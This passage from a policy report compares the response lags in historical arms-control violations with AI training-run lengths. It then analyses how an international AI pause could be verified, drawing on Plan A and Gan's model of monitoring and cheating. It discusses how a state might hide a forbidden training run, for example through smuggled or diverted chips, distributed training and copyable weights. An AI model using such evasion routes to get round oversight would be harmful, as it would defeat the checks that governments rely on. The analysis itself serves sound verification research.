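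In most of the five cases, one leader could also order compliance and have it carried out quickly. The Krasnoyarsk case fits least well, since several senior officials shaped the Soviet position, but even there Gorbachev could halt construction. Kim Jong Il and Vladimir Putin had at least as much power to comply and chose not to. Such power therefore explains why a willing government can move fast, but it does little to explain why a government becomes willing.

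How much a state had to give up may matter more. The Soviet missiles, the South African shafts, the Taiwanese plant and the Libyan centrifuges were all unfinished or barely in use. The other side usually offered something in return, such as removing the Jupiter missiles or ending sanctions, or settled for less than it had first demanded. In the Krasnoyarsk dispute the United States refused to trade concessions, and in the 9M729 dispute it wanted Russia to admit the violation before discussing a remedy.

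These cases do not show how likely a fast response is. They were chosen because they ended quickly, which leaves out governments that faced similar pressure and did not give in, so five successes could come from ten attempts or from a hundred. Some successes are probably missing too, since a government that gives in privately has good reason to keep it secret. Speed is also a poor test of success, since North Korea kept its nuclear weapons even though the Security Council usually voted within weeks of its nuclear tests.

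## What comparative studies say about the causes of delay

A few researchers have compared violations to find out what the cases with slow responses have in common. Each study covers three to eight cases, and the researchers disagree about how much arms control is worth.

Koch and colleagues examined four cases: Germany's breaches of the Treaty of Versailles, the Krasnoyarsk radar, Iraq's defiance of UN disarmament resolutions after 1991, and North Korea's nuclear programme up to 2009. They asked the same 12 questions about each, covering the violator's motives, whether it had accepted the agreement freely, how easily it could hide the violation, and what the other side tried. They concluded that unequal stakes may matter most. In three of the four cases, the violator generally cared more about breaking the rules than others did about enforcing them. They also found that governments are more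 likely to break agreements forced on them, that agreements between two countries are easier to enforce than those among many, and that threatening military action may work best against the hardest violators.

The Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency paid for the study, and its authors are sceptical of arms control. They doubt that the United States gained much from the ABM Treaty, and want to replace Reagan's motto "trust but verify" with "verify but still don't trust". They also chose cases that lasted for years, so that they could follow how each side's behaviour changed, which meant the study was bound to find slow responses. Their claim about agreements between two countries rests on a single success, the Krasnoyarsk radar. But the 9M729 dispute also involved only two parties, and it ended the year after they published, with the treaty gone and the missile still deployed.

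### Germany and the Versailles limits

The Treaty of Versailles, which took effect in January 1920, cut the German army to 100,000 men and banned tanks, military aircraft, submarines and chemical weapons. Allied inspectors had the right to go anywhere in Germany at any time. But there were too few of them, and they had to work through a German liaison committee that often blocked or delayed their visits. The Germans almost always knew about surprise inspections in advance.

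The German army began evading the limits at once. It revived its banned General Staff as the "Troops Office", had tanks designed under the name of tractors, and helped train almost a thousand pilots, mechanics and engineers at a secret air base in the Soviet Union. German companies also developed guns and submarines abroad, which the treaty did not explicitly forbid. None of these steps changed the military balance by itself, and Britain considered most of them unimportant. Koch and colleagues note that few observers understood the steps' common purpose, which was to prepare for a much larger army later.

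Threats worked best when Britain and France made them together. In the summer of 1920 they threatened to occupy German territory over missed deadlines, and Germany quickly met most of their demands. A second ultimatum in 1921 also brought concessions. But France wanted every clause enforced, while Britain thought the terms harsh and worried more about keeping Germany stable.

By late 1924 the two governments had hinted that they would withdraw their troops from the northern Rhineland in January 1925 if German disarmament was satisfactory. That December the inspectors reported that it was not, and the troops stayed another year. In October 1925 Germany signed the Locarno Pact, which promised peace on its western borders. The troops left in January 1926 and the inspectors a year later, although most of the violations continued.

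The Allies did not lack information. In December 1926 Philipp Scheidemann, a former head of the German government, described Germany's violations at length in parliament. The Allies already knew about almost everything he mentioned except the cooperation with the Soviet Union, and his speech changed nothing.

Hitler rearmed in secret for two years and renounced the limits in March 1935. Three months later, Britain signed an agreement that let Germany build a navy with 35 per cent of British tonnage, including submarines. In March 1936, almost 16 years after the first Allied threats, German troops marched into the Rhineland, where the treaty allowed none. According to Koch and colleagues, historians agree that British or French forces could have driven them out quickly, but both governments overestimated German strength.

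### A possible breach settled with red paint

Podvig and Woolf compared three disputes between Washington and Moscow: the radar, the 9M729 and the Russian RS-24 missile. They wrote for the UN's disarmament research institute, with Norwegian funding, and have more faith in treaties than Koch and colleagues do. They think the outcome depends mainly on whether both governments still see arms control as a good way to protect themselves.

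START banned adding warheads to an existing type of missile. The RS-24 was essentially a Topol-M with several warheads instead of one, but in 2007 the treaty's commission let it count as a new type after the two sides agreed on the paint and the red box. Russia had a strong motive for wanting the RS-24, because its total number of warheads was about to fall steeply. In the early 2000s the Topol-M was the only long-range land-based missile Russia was producing, and it was replacing older missiles that carried several warheads each.

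The settlement let Russia deploy hundreds more warheads than it otherwise could have. The United States pressed its complaint about the Krasnoyarsk radar for six years, although the radar had almost no military value. American governments evidently did not choose disputes by military importance alone. In 2007 START had only two years left to run, which may have made the new missile seem less worth disputing.

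Podvig and Woolf also give American firmness less credit for ending the Krasnoyarsk dispute than Koch and colleagues do, and put more weight on both governments' wish for new treaties. They agree that firmness probably helped, but think the American demands may have been too harsh. The 9M729 case suggests that firmness is not enough when the violator no longer wants the treaty.

### More enforcers, less agreement

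When many countries share responsibility for enforcement, most of them have little reason to act, because a violation often threatens only a few. Roberts added that large treaties depend on a few especially interested states to get the others to act, and that the United States, the country best able to do this, took only an occasional interest. The Security Council's membership also changes. Koch and colleagues count 59 countries that held temporary seats during the 12 years of the Iraqi case, and conclude that the Council could not have stayed united for so long.

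Rivalry between states also contributes to delay. In *WMD Compliance and Enforcement in a Changing Global Context*, Wunderlich, Müller and Jakob (2021) compare how states have tried to control chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. They warn that strategic competition is creating uncertainties that endanger stability and have far-reaching effects on arms control agreements. Their concern fits the Syrian chemical weapons case, in which Russia helped to disarm its ally in 2013 but vetoed sanctions against it in 2017.

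Findlay, a former Australian diplomat, studied how the IAEA handled all eight countries that its staff had reported to the Board for safeguards violations by 2015. The study, funded by the Carnegie and MacArthur foundations, drew on the Agency's reports and on interviews with its current and former staff. By then the Agency had written 53 reports on Iran, about 57 on North Korea and 15 on Syria in response to the Board's requests for more information.

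Findlay (2016), in *IAEA Noncompliance Reporting and the Iran Case*, gives several reasons for the Board's caution. Some members doubt the evidence, which has become more technical, and others want to give the accused state time to correct itself. The Board may also prefer to keep control of a case rather than pass it to an unpredictable Council. Findlay calls the IAEA's founding statute "charmingly naive" for assuming that violations would be dealt with quickly.

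Findlay also explains why the Agency's staff stopped using the word "non-compliance" in 2003. The Bush administration had pressed them to apply it to Iran, expecting it to trigger a referral. The Agency's lawyers advised Director General ElBaradei that he could choose which term to use, and he wrote "breaches" instead.

### How often intelligence is wrong

Poor intelligence could delay a response before any of these arguments begin. Bollfrass, then a researcher at Harvard, described in Good Authority a comparison of Cold War estimates. American and British estimates were right well over 90 per cent of the time, while the East and West German agencies were wrong about half the time. The agencies did worse on large, complex programmes and on those that relied heavily on imports. Bollfrass thinks agencies have a worse reputation than they deserve because inquiries examine their failures and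 ignore their routine successes.

A high success rate can still leave governments with little warning, because an agency can be right year after year about countries making no progress towards a bomb and then miss the one that is. Underestimates, which Bollfrass found to be common, also leave less time to respond.

### Where the time went

The table divides the response lag in seven cases into three parts, in months. Open lags run to December 2026, except Germany's, which runs from the threats of summer 1920 to March 1935. The judgement is ElBaradei's June 2003 report for Iran and the Board's April 1993 finding for North Korea's plutonium.

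| Case | Detection to judgement | Judgement to first costly response | First costly response to effective response | Response lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German rearmament | About 0 | About 54 | None after 122 | Open at 176 |
| Krasnoyarsk radar | 0–5 | 29–34 | 48 | 82 |
| North Korea's plutonium | 7–10 | 14 | 4 | 25–28 |
| North Korea's enrichment | About 39 | 2 | None after 289 | Open at about 330 |
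| Iran, first case | 10 | 42 | 109 | 161, if the 2015 deal counts as effective |
| Al Kibar reactor | 14–26 | 6 | 0 | 20–32 |
| 9M729 missile | 34–46 | 73 | None after 108 | Open at 215–227 |

In five of the seven cases, the longest wait came after the first penalty. That penalty was often mild, such as a longer occupation of part of the Rhineland or American research on a new missile. Imposing the same penalty sooner would have shortened the wait before it, but the violator might have held out just as long afterwards.

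Two cases ended soon after the first response that harmed the violator. Israel's strike destroyed the Syrian reactor the same day. North Korea froze its plutonium production four months after the IAEA cut off most technical assistance, but what the United States offered in return for the freeze probably mattered much more than the cut.

### Which explanations fit

Ambiguous evidence explains much of the delay in judging whether a violation had occurred, notably with the Syrian reactor and the Russian missile. But the disputes over German violations and the Krasnoyarsk radar lasted for years even though the Allies knew what Germany was doing and the United States identified the radar almost at once.

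The need to protect sources clearly slowed the response in only one case in the table, the 9M729. Scheidemann's speech suggests that publishing evidence sooner does not help much if governments have already decided not to act.

Competing priorities come up in almost every case. Britain and France wanted good relations with Germany, the Obama administration wanted to save the INF Treaty, and European governments wanted to keep talking to Iran. But governments always have other priorities, even when they settle a dispute in weeks, so competing priorities can't explain why some cases are slower than others without some measure of how strong those priorities were.

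Vetoes can't explain the delays in the German, Krasnoyarsk or 9M729 cases, because none of them depended on the Security Council. They matter more for North Korea, where China's opposition helped keep the Council from acting for years. The Council later imposed heavy sanctions on both North Korea and Iran, but these did not quickly stop either programme, so the absence of a veto does not ensure an effective response.

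Low military stakes made it safe to wait over Krasnoyarsk. But governments often moved no faster when the stakes were high, as with North Korea's bomb programme, so low stakes are probably not the main cause of delay. The German case also shows how a government can excuse each small breach until the breaches together become dangerous.

The violator's power is also a weak explanation for delay. Germany was nearly disarmed in the 1920s and North Korea was poor, but both held out longer than the Soviet Union did over its radar. The enforcers' beliefs about the violator's power could matter more, as in the Rhineland in 1936.

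Koch and colleagues' explanation, unequal stakes, fits the table best. Germany, North Korea and Russia kept weapons they valued highly, while Gorbachev gave up a half-built radar to get a treaty he wanted more. But this explanation risks being circular, because researchers often judge how much a government cared by how long it resisted, and then use that to explain the resistance. Podvig and Woolf's explanation has a similar problem, since commitment to arms control is easiest to see after a government has compromised. Seven cases are also too few to separate these causes when several apply at once.

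### Missing cases

Leaving out unfinished cases makes responses look much faster. The median lag is about 55 months for the four cases with an end date, but 161 months for all seven. The 161-month median will not change when the three unfinished cases end, because they have already lasted longer than that. If the 2015 deal does not count as an effective response to Iran, the median for all seven is at least 176 months.

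Undetected violations have no lag, because the lag starts at detection. According to Koch and colleagues, the Allies never discovered Germany's tanks disguised as tractors. A violation discovered late can also have a short lag, even if it had been going on for years.

Disputes settled in secret are missing from the record, so the known cases probably make responses look slower than they are. The dispute over the RS-24 missile was nearly left out as well, because the United States never formally raised it as a compliance concern. Podvig and Woolf also leave out disputes in which Moscow accused Washington, though they think their conclusions would still hold.

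A better estimate would need a list of suspected violations that includes the minor ones and those settled quietly. The IAEA's annual Safeguards Implementation Report could supply some of the nuclear cases. In 2015 the Agency was keeping that report confidential, and Findlay recommended publishing it with more detail on each country.

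## The length of AI training runs set against the historical lags

The shortest response lag in those seven cases was 20 to 32 months, for the reactor at Al Kibar. A large AI training run takes about three months. Epoch AI lists training times for well over a hundred notable models, six of which took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train.

| Model | Developer | Released | Operations (× 10²⁵) | Days of training |
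|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | March 2023 | 2.1 | 95 |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | Google DeepMind | December 2023 | 5.0 | 100 |
| Mistral Large | Mistral AI | February 2024 | 1.1 | 104 |
| Nemotron-4 340B | Nvidia | June 2024 | 1.8 | 92 |
| Llama 3.1-405B | Meta | July 2024 | 3.8 | 89 |
| Grok 3 | xAI | February 2025 | 35 | 90 |

The median length of the training runs is 93.5 days. Grok 3 needed about 17 times as much computation as GPT-4 but took slightly less time to train, so xAI must have used many more chips or much faster ones. Developers with less hardware may take longer. The Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi spent 180 days training Falcon-180B, which used less than a fifth of GPT-4's computation.

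The newest model on the list dates from July 2025, so today's runs could be longer. In a sample of 38 leading language models, Epoch AI found that training times had grown by a factor of about 1.4 each year since 2020. It expects them to reach its nine-month economic limit around 2027.

That limit exists because chips and algorithms keep improving. A developer that wants the best possible model by a certain date can start early and train for longer, or start late with better tools. Suppose progress makes the same budget g times as productive each year. A run of L years that ends on the chosen date then achieves an amount of training proportional to

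L × g^(−L)

The best length for a training run, in years, is L = 1/ln g, where g is the factor by which effective computation per dollar grows each year. Epoch AI estimates that algorithms improve about threefold a year and that chips give 1.35 times as much computation for the same price. That makes g about 4.05 and the best length 8.6 months.

If a successful halt on AI development slowed progress to a factor of 1.5 a year, the best length for a training run would be about 30 months. A violator with few chips might then choose a run much longer than nine months, which would give other governments more time to respond.

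### The lags counted in runs

The next table divides some of the historical lags by a three-month run, using the median of 93.5 days, and by a nine-month one.

| Case | Time taken | Three-month runs | Nine-month runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cuba, photographs to Khrushchev's announcement | 14 days | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| South Africa, Soviet photographs to assurances | 51 days | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Al Kibar, interior photographs to strike | 6 months | 2 | 0.7 |
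| Al Kibar, detection to strike | 20–32 months | 7–10 | 2–4 |
| North Korea's plutonium, detection to freeze | 25–28 months | 8–9 | 3 |
| Krasnoyarsk radar, detection to promise | 74 months | 24 | 8 |
| Iran's first case, if the 2015 deal counts as effective | 161 months | 52 | 18 |
| 9M729 missile, still open | 215–227 months | 70–74 | 24–25 |

With three-month training runs, a violator could have trained 24 models one after another during the Krasnoyarsk dispute, and two in the six months between Israel recognising the Syrian reactor and destroying it. But a violator might need only one model, and the time to respond runs out when that training run ends. Only the Cuban and South African responses in the table took less than three months, and the South African one did not end the bomb programme.

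### How fast the models improve

Counting runs doesn't show how much better each model would be. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, measures progress by a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the time horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. The best public models have reached time horizons of up to 27 hours.

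At that rate, the horizon would grow about 3.2-fold during a six-month delay, from 27 hours to 86. Over 74 months it would grow 1.5 million-fold, to more than 20,000 years of full-time work, though a figure that large reflects the compounding more than the likely progress of AI.

Over 74 months, small changes in the doubling time make a large difference. *METR Time Horizons* gives METR's older estimate as seven months. Using it instead would cut the result after 74 months from 20,000 years of work to about 20, whereas after six months the results differ by less than a factor of two. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation. But a doubling time 10 per cent longer would still remove almost three quarters of the growth over 74 months.

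It is also unclear what a horizon of several years would mean. METR (2026) notes that its tasks are all self-contained, while most work that takes people months requires collaboration. None of the tasks involves repeated exchanges with a human, so they can't show whether a model with a three-year horizon could take over a three-year project.

Forecasts of the pace have been unreliable too. *METR Time Horizons* estimated it at about tenfold a year and predicted that it would slow in 2026 or 2027. It had not slowed by November 2026, since a doubling every 3.6 months is still tenfold a year. But the trend comes from companies that are racing each other with most of the world's AI chips, and a hidden project under an agreement would have far fewer chips.

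### Giving up a radar and giving up a model

The Soviet Union could still give up its radar after six years because the radar remained in place. Satellites could observe the demolition, and nobody could have hidden a second copy of such a large structure.

A trained model is a file of numbers called weights. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) calls AI systems "trivially copyable", and smaller ones can run on consumer hardware. A government that agreed to give up a forbidden model could wipe its disks in front of inspectors, but could not prove that it had no other copy. Sanctions might still make it promise to delete the weights, but could not give other governments the assurance they got from watching the radar come down.

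Iran's enriched uranium, which inspectors have lost track of, is a closer comparison to a trained model than the radar is. But Iran can't copy its uranium, so inspectors would solve most of the problem by finding and removing all the uranium in their records. If they found one copy of a model, or ten, they still wouldn't know how many remained.

The weights are much less useful without chips to run them on, especially if the model is large and a government wants to use it for many tasks at once. Taking away the chips could limit the benefit even after training has ended. But it would not undo anything the model had already done, such as finding a way into a rival's computer networks or helping to design its successor.

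Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest securing model weights inside a closely monitored data centre to keep them from leaving. This could work where a government has declared the site and accepted the controls, but a secret site would have no such controls.

### What a hidden project needs first

A state that decides to cheat needs chips, a building and a great deal of electricity before it can start a large training run. Even the fastest-built frontier data centre took about four months to build. Most of these preparations leave physical traces.

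Outsiders can learn a lot about a large data centre. In 2026 Epoch AI's *Our latest work* described an estimate that Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia had 7 per cent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, the world's largest AI data centre, though Huawei was not trying to hide the site from inspectors.

Chips are easier to hide than buildings. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025, despite American export controls. The H100 is an Nvidia chip that analysts use as a unit of computing power. The median estimate, 660,000, is about a third of China's total. A large number of chips can therefore go missing, but these presumably went to many different buyers, so the figure isn't evidence that anyone could assemble that many in secret.

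A violator might not need to put all its chips in one place, because advances in distributed training will let many data centres share a single run. Scher and Thiergart therefore recommend tracking chips from the factory instead of relying on finding secret buildings, and think inspectors may have to monitor even fairly small sites.

Developers use most of their research computing for experiments and models they never release, rather than for final training runs. Epoch AI estimates that final runs account for about 12 per cent of research computing spending at MiniMax, a Chinese developer, excluding its video models. At that ratio, a project would need about eight times as much computing as its final run. A violator could avoid some of this computing by using published methods or by finishing its experiments before the ban.

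Some experiments are also too small to find reliably. Scher cites a study of the algorithmic innovations behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that about half were developed with less computing power than eight H100 chips provide. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so to move beyond the existing frontier, a project eventually needs more chips.

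The lead that one forbidden model would give its owner depends partly on whether AI can speed up its own development without more chips. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) argues that AI labour has already roughly doubled the pace of research without being limited by a shortage of computing power, but finds it plausible that a shortage will slow research later. Even a modest lead could grow without such a shortage, but with one, a small hidden cluster would tend to fall behind any larger project that the agreement allows.

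### Plan A's estimate

The most detailed public attempt to estimate the size of a hidden AI project is in *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo. In the scenario, the United States and China agree to control the supply of AI chips and move existing ones to data centres that both countries can inspect. This delays superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at almost everything, from 2030 to 2040.

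In *Introducing Plan A* (2026), Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario's text but is not a listed author, says the two governments could trace about 98.5 per cent of existing chips. Most of these are in enormous data centres, and the governments could trace the others through the records of manufacturers and their customers. If China hid the remaining 1.5 per cent and used them to build the most dangerous AI it could, it would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. Rodriguez and Cox, who also summarise the plan, likewise say that a project using smuggled chips could not keep pace with open projects.

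If speed depended on chips alone, a hidden project with 1.5 per cent of the world's supply would need 67 years to do what the whole supply does in one. A decade is short by comparison, even though the group thinks that companies racing without a deal would reach superintelligence in 2030. The estimate allows for the hidden project to gain from other people's ideas, which matters because the plan would make most AI research public.

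The decade is also the time needed to gain a decisive advantage, which is much harder than completing one forbidden run. In the scenario, the hidden project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents, against roughly 200 million worldwide at the start of 2029. If each chip performed 400 trillion useful operations a second, about 40 per cent of its rated speed, the project could repeat the training of Grok 3 in about three weeks. A project still years from superintelligence could therefore break a ban on runs of that size in less than a month. Whether governments have weeks or years to respond depends heavily on what they have agreed to prevent.

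Critics mostly doubt that chips will remain the bottleneck. One commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement expects researchers to discover and publish an algorithm efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware. The commenter wants restrictions on publishing such research, like those governments already have for nuclear weapons. Another replied that the plan includes significant measures to slow algorithmic progress. A third largely agreed with the AI Futures Project, arguing that about 90 per cent of that progress depends on large amounts of computing, but called this an important crux.

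One co-author of the plan was open to stricter limits on researchers, but worried that the limits would make it harder for the public to judge the risks. Alexander accepts a version of the critics' point. AI that now takes a city-sized data centre to train might one day be trainable on a university laboratory's hardware, which would make a deal between governments that don't trust each other impossible to verify. He thinks such a deal could remain verifiable for a few decades at most.

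### Caught while building, and caught while training

Suppose an agreement bans both large training runs and undeclared data centres. A state starts building a hidden data centre on 1 January. Construction takes eight months, and the training run takes another three. A satellite photographs the site at the end of March, which leaves eight months before the model is finished.

Several of the historical responses would fit within that time, including Israel's response to the Syrian reactor, which took six months, and the Libyan case, which took 76 days. Other governments might still be able to intercept the chips before they reach the site. The violator does not have a trained model yet, so it has less to give up, and there is no model to copy.

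The response time would depend heavily on how quickly analysts recognised the building. American analysts looked at the Syrian reactor for 14 to 26 months before they understood what it was, and a forbidden data centre looks much like an ordinary one. The ban on undeclared sites helps because inspectors would only have to show that the building was a data centre and that nobody had declared it. If the agreement banned only the training run, they would have to guess what the state meant to do with the chips or wait for the run to begin.

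In the second case, the state diverts chips from several existing data centres to a secret 94-day run, without building anything new. Another government learns of the run on day 47, when 47 days remain. A response as fast as the one in the Cuban case would come with a month to spare, but one as slow as in the South African case, counted from the Soviet photographs, would come four days after the run ended. The Security Council might pass a resolution within 47 days, as it usually did after North Korea's nuclear tests, but the resolution would not by itself stop the run. A board that met every three months, like the IAEA's, might not have a regular meeting before the run ended.

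The accused state could also say that the chips were doing permitted work. Scher and Thiergart think inspectors would have difficulty disproving this from outside measurements such as power consumption if a well-resourced government were trying to deceive them. Access to the code would help, but the state could spend much of the remaining 47 days negotiating over that access.

A smaller cluster would leave more time to respond in the second case. With a fifth of the chips, the same run would take 470 days, so detection at the halfway point would leave almost eight months. That is about as long as in the first case, although the violator would already have a half-trained model. Developers routinely save copies of a model during training in case something breaks, so a state that stopped on day 235 could keep the latest copy and resume training later on other chips. An effective response would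 have to prevent the state from getting those chips.

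## A formal model of response time in an AI pause

The time available for a response also affects whether governments would agree to stop AI development. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models two countries deciding whether to pause, as the United States and China do in Plan A. Gan finds that a pause becomes harder to enforce the longer it lasts, even if nobody cheats.

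### A lead that buys less time each month

In Gan's main example, one country is six months behind the other. During the pause, both stop improving their models but continue safety research. Either can cheat by secretly continuing to improve its models. If the other finds out soon enough, it restarts its own programme and the two race. Otherwise the violator gets ahead, and Gan assumes it wins strategic control.

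In the model, a follower six months behind would need 12 months to catch up with a leader that had stopped. The follower initially owes 81 per cent of its progress to the leader's work, and it has less to copy as the gap closes. The starting figures are judgements from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, which puts the American lead over China at about four to eight months. The paper estimates that China would take about a year to catch up if the United States halted, because much of China's progress comes from using American models and algorithms.

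Both countries keep adding chips during the pause. Gan assumes that computing capacity doubles every six months, which doubles the speed of research every year. A follower that starts cheating after one year would catch up in 8.61 months, and one that starts after two years would catch up in 5.74. The gap between the two countries' models stays the same throughout, so it is a poor guide to how much time the leader has. The AI Futures Project also worries about this build-up and calls the spare computing power "dry tinder" for very fast progress once an agreement ends.

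### The chance of catching a violator in time

A finding helps only if it leaves the other country enough time to restart. The response window, w, is therefore the catch-up time minus the delay in responding. This applies the earlier condition D + R < C, but the deadline is now the moment when the violator catches up.

Inspectors discover a secret programme at random, at an average rate of m findings a month. To get the chance that they discover it within the window, divide the window into n short intervals. The chance of finding nothing in any one interval is about 1 − mw/n, so the chance of finding nothing in all of them is (1 − mw/n)ⁿ. As the intervals get shorter, this approaches e^(−mw). The chance of at least one finding in time is

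r = 1 − e^(−mw)

Whether that chance deters a government depends on what it could win or lose. Gan gives each country a payoff of 2.5 if both pause and 1.0 if both race. A country that cheats successfully gets 3.2, and the one that waited gets 0.6. These payoffs combine the value of survival, the value of control, the cost of development and the risk of a catastrophe, which rises from 10 per cent if both pause to 40 per cent if both race.

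Successful cheating therefore leaves a country 0.7 better off than keeping the agreement, and failed cheating leaves it 1.5 worse off. In the symbols used earlier for Iklé's argument, G is 0.7 and L is 1.5. Cheating stops being worthwhile when r × 1.5 is at least (1 − r) × 0.7, which happens once r reaches about 32 per cent.

Such a low chance is enough because a violator has a lot to lose. When another state responds by restarting its own programme, that is restoration in Iklé's sense, but here the violator also loses the pause, which it values much more than the race.

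A 32 per cent chance of discovering a secret programme within a 12-month window requires only 0.032 findings a month. At that rate, inspectors would need 31 months on average to discover one, so a government that cheated would succeed 68 per cent of the time. The agreement relies on governments deciding not to cheat, and gives little protection against one that misjudges the odds or wants control more than Gan supposes. Cutting a cheating government's chance of success to 10 per cent would require six times as many findings.

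### When monitoring costs more than the pause is worth

Monitoring costs each country 27 × m in Gan's example. Pausing is worth 1.5 more to each than racing, so neither will pay for more than 1.5/27, or 0.056, findings a month. Calling the cost per unit k, an agreement needs a rate of monitoring that satisfies

ln(1 + G/L) / w ≤ m ≤ L/k

The left side is the least monitoring that deters cheating, and the right side is the most that both countries will buy. They are equal when w is 6.89 months, which Gan calls the critical window. If the window is shorter, enough monitoring could still deter cheating, but the countries would rather race than pay for it.

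The last column of the table is calculated by subtracting 6.89 months from the catch-up time.

| Months into the pause | Catch-up time (months) | Findings a month needed with no delay | Longest workable delay in responding (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.032 | 5.1 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.037 | 3.4 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.045 | 1.7 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.054 | 0.2 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.067 | None |

If each country could restart at once, cooperation could be sustained until month 18.9. A one-month delay in restarting shortens that to month 14.8, and a two-month delay to month 10.9. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the no-delay limit to month 31.8, while doubling the cost rules out an agreement from the start. The pause in Gan's example lasts 36 months, and the one in Plan A lasts five years.

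Even before those dates, the model shows only that an agreement could hold. If each country expects the other to race, both will.

### Historical delays in the model

At the start of the pause, the longest workable delay is 5.1 months. Israel took six months to destroy the Syrian reactor after obtaining the interior photographs, which would be too slow from the first day. Based on interpolation between Gan's figures, a 76-day delay, as in the Libyan case, would work until about month 9, and a 14-day delay, as in the Cuban case, until about month 17. If monitoring cost half as much, a six-month delay would also work until about month 9.

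But the response in Gan's model is much easier than any of these. The injured country only has to restart its own programme, not make the violator stop. Restarting needs no vote by an international board and no agreement with anyone else, so most of the delays in the IAEA and Security Council cases would not arise.

The end of the nuclear test moratorium in 1961 is a closer comparison. The United States and the Soviet Union had stopped testing in 1958 without a treaty. On 1 September 1961 the Soviet Union began a series of more than 40 tests in two months. It had secretly prepared for many months, according to President Kennedy's address *Nuclear Testing and Disarmament* (1962). The *White House Statement on Soviet Resumption of Nuclear Weapons Tests* said that the United States now had to decide "what its own national interests require".

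Four days after the first Soviet test, Kennedy (1961), in *Statement by the President on Ordering Resumption of Underground Nuclear Tests*, announced that American tests would resume in laboratories and underground. The first underground explosion followed on 15 September, two weeks after the Soviet one. Kennedy approved atmospheric tests on 10 October. Air Force Magazine (2012) says the United States planned and carried them out in record time, but they did not begin until late April 1962, almost eight months after the first Soviet test. This was well over the 5.1 months allowed in Gan's model.

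Kennedy said in the March 1962 address that the government had thoroughly explored keeping its laboratories on standby and found this "impossible of execution". He argued that leading scientists would not stay focused on an experiment that might never happen. In January 1963 he sounded more confident. He postponed some tests during negotiations and said the country remained ready to resume "at any time" (Kennedy 1963, *Statement by the President on Postponing Underground Testing in Nevada*). By then the country had an active test programme again, which is easier to interrupt briefly than to revive after three years.

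An AI programme might restart faster, because its chips and many of its researchers would have been busy with safety research or serving customers. But Plan A would refit data centres so that they could only run finished models, and reversing that would presumably take time. Gan's date of month 18.9 assumes no delay in restarting, so any delay would make it later.

The delay in 1962 also did less damage than a similar one would in Gan's model, where a country that responds after the other has overtaken it has already lost. Kennedy said the Soviet tests had not by themselves given the Soviet Union nuclear superiority, though another series might if the United States stood still.

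### How much the invented values matter

Gan says that no evidence guides the values placed on survival and control, and changing them moves the dates a lot. In the main example, control is worth 4 and survival is worth 1. If control were worth 8, Gan's formulas would give a critical window of 8.9 months, and cooperation would end around month 11 instead of month 19.

A higher risk of catastrophe can make cheating harder to deter. In Gan's simulation of AI development, a full-speed race carries an 80 per cent chance of catastrophe, twice the figure in the main example. At that risk, a country that discovered cheating would rather keep waiting than restart. The share of control it regained would be worth only 0.4 after allowing for the catastrophe, less than the 0.6 it would lose by restarting instead of waiting. Its threat to restart is therefore not believable, and no amount of monitoring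 can deter cheating. The threat becomes believable after 6.1 months, once safety research has made a race less dangerous, and the agreement can last from then until month 10.4.

A safer race doesn't help either. If a race carried a 28 per cent risk, each country would readily resume racing, but the pause would be worth so little that cooperation would end almost immediately. The pause works best at an intermediate level of risk, where countries want to avoid a race but can still credibly threaten to restart one.

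### What inspectors would have to find

In the model, every finding is true and both countries learn of it, but real evidence can be inconclusive. On 7 September 1961, almost three years after the test moratorium began, American intelligence agencies still left open whether the Soviet Union had been testing secretly all along (*Special National Intelligence Estimate, SNIE 11–11–61*, 1961).

*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of Plan A, predicts that AI will produce more disputes of this kind. Radar can show that missiles are in the air, but judging whether an AI project is dangerous might fall to a panel of experts who disagree. The critique also objects that Plan A has no procedure for settling such disputes before the leaders start threatening each other. One of the plan's authors replied that the plan would still be better than the present situation and invited suggestions for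 a better structure.

The parties would find it easier to agree that a secret data centre is a violation than that an idea is dangerous. Still, confirming any finding delays the response, and a two-month delay would shorten the agreement by eight months. A false alarm could do more harm than the delay, since it might start a race that nobody intended.

Nobody knows what rate of findings inspectors could achieve. *How to Catch a GPU* puts the size of a detectable site at 10,000 H100-equivalents, but this estimate rests on a single analysis, and according to the survey, researchers have not studied active concealment enough. *Additional research for Plan A* reports that members of the plan's team had different intuitions about covert projects.

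However, Gan probably overestimates the violator's speed. The follower in the model secretly continues its whole normal programme, but a real one would have to hide its chips and could probably use only some of them. Gan calculates that cutting the follower's own research speed by a quarter would lengthen its initial catch-up time from 12 months to 13.5.

### Closer rivals

The leader could cheat too, and Gan assumes that the follower would always have 12 months to respond. But the leader's secret programme would also speed up as chips accumulated. If the leader needed to match the progress of the first 12 months of full-speed development, the last workable date would fall from month 18.9 to month 12.4. The date would stay at month 18.9 if the leader had to complete all 18 months of development that Gan models.

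Countries have less time to respond when they are more evenly matched. A follower that is six months behind but has as much computing power as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months. Deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the main example, which is more than the countries would pay for. If monitoring cost half as much, an agreement could at least begin.

Anthropic's *2028 AI leadership* says that democracies have a substantial lead in computing power, which would make the United States and China less alike than this. The critique of Plan A puts the American lead in models at perhaps eight months but says it is unclear whether that lead will grow or shrink.

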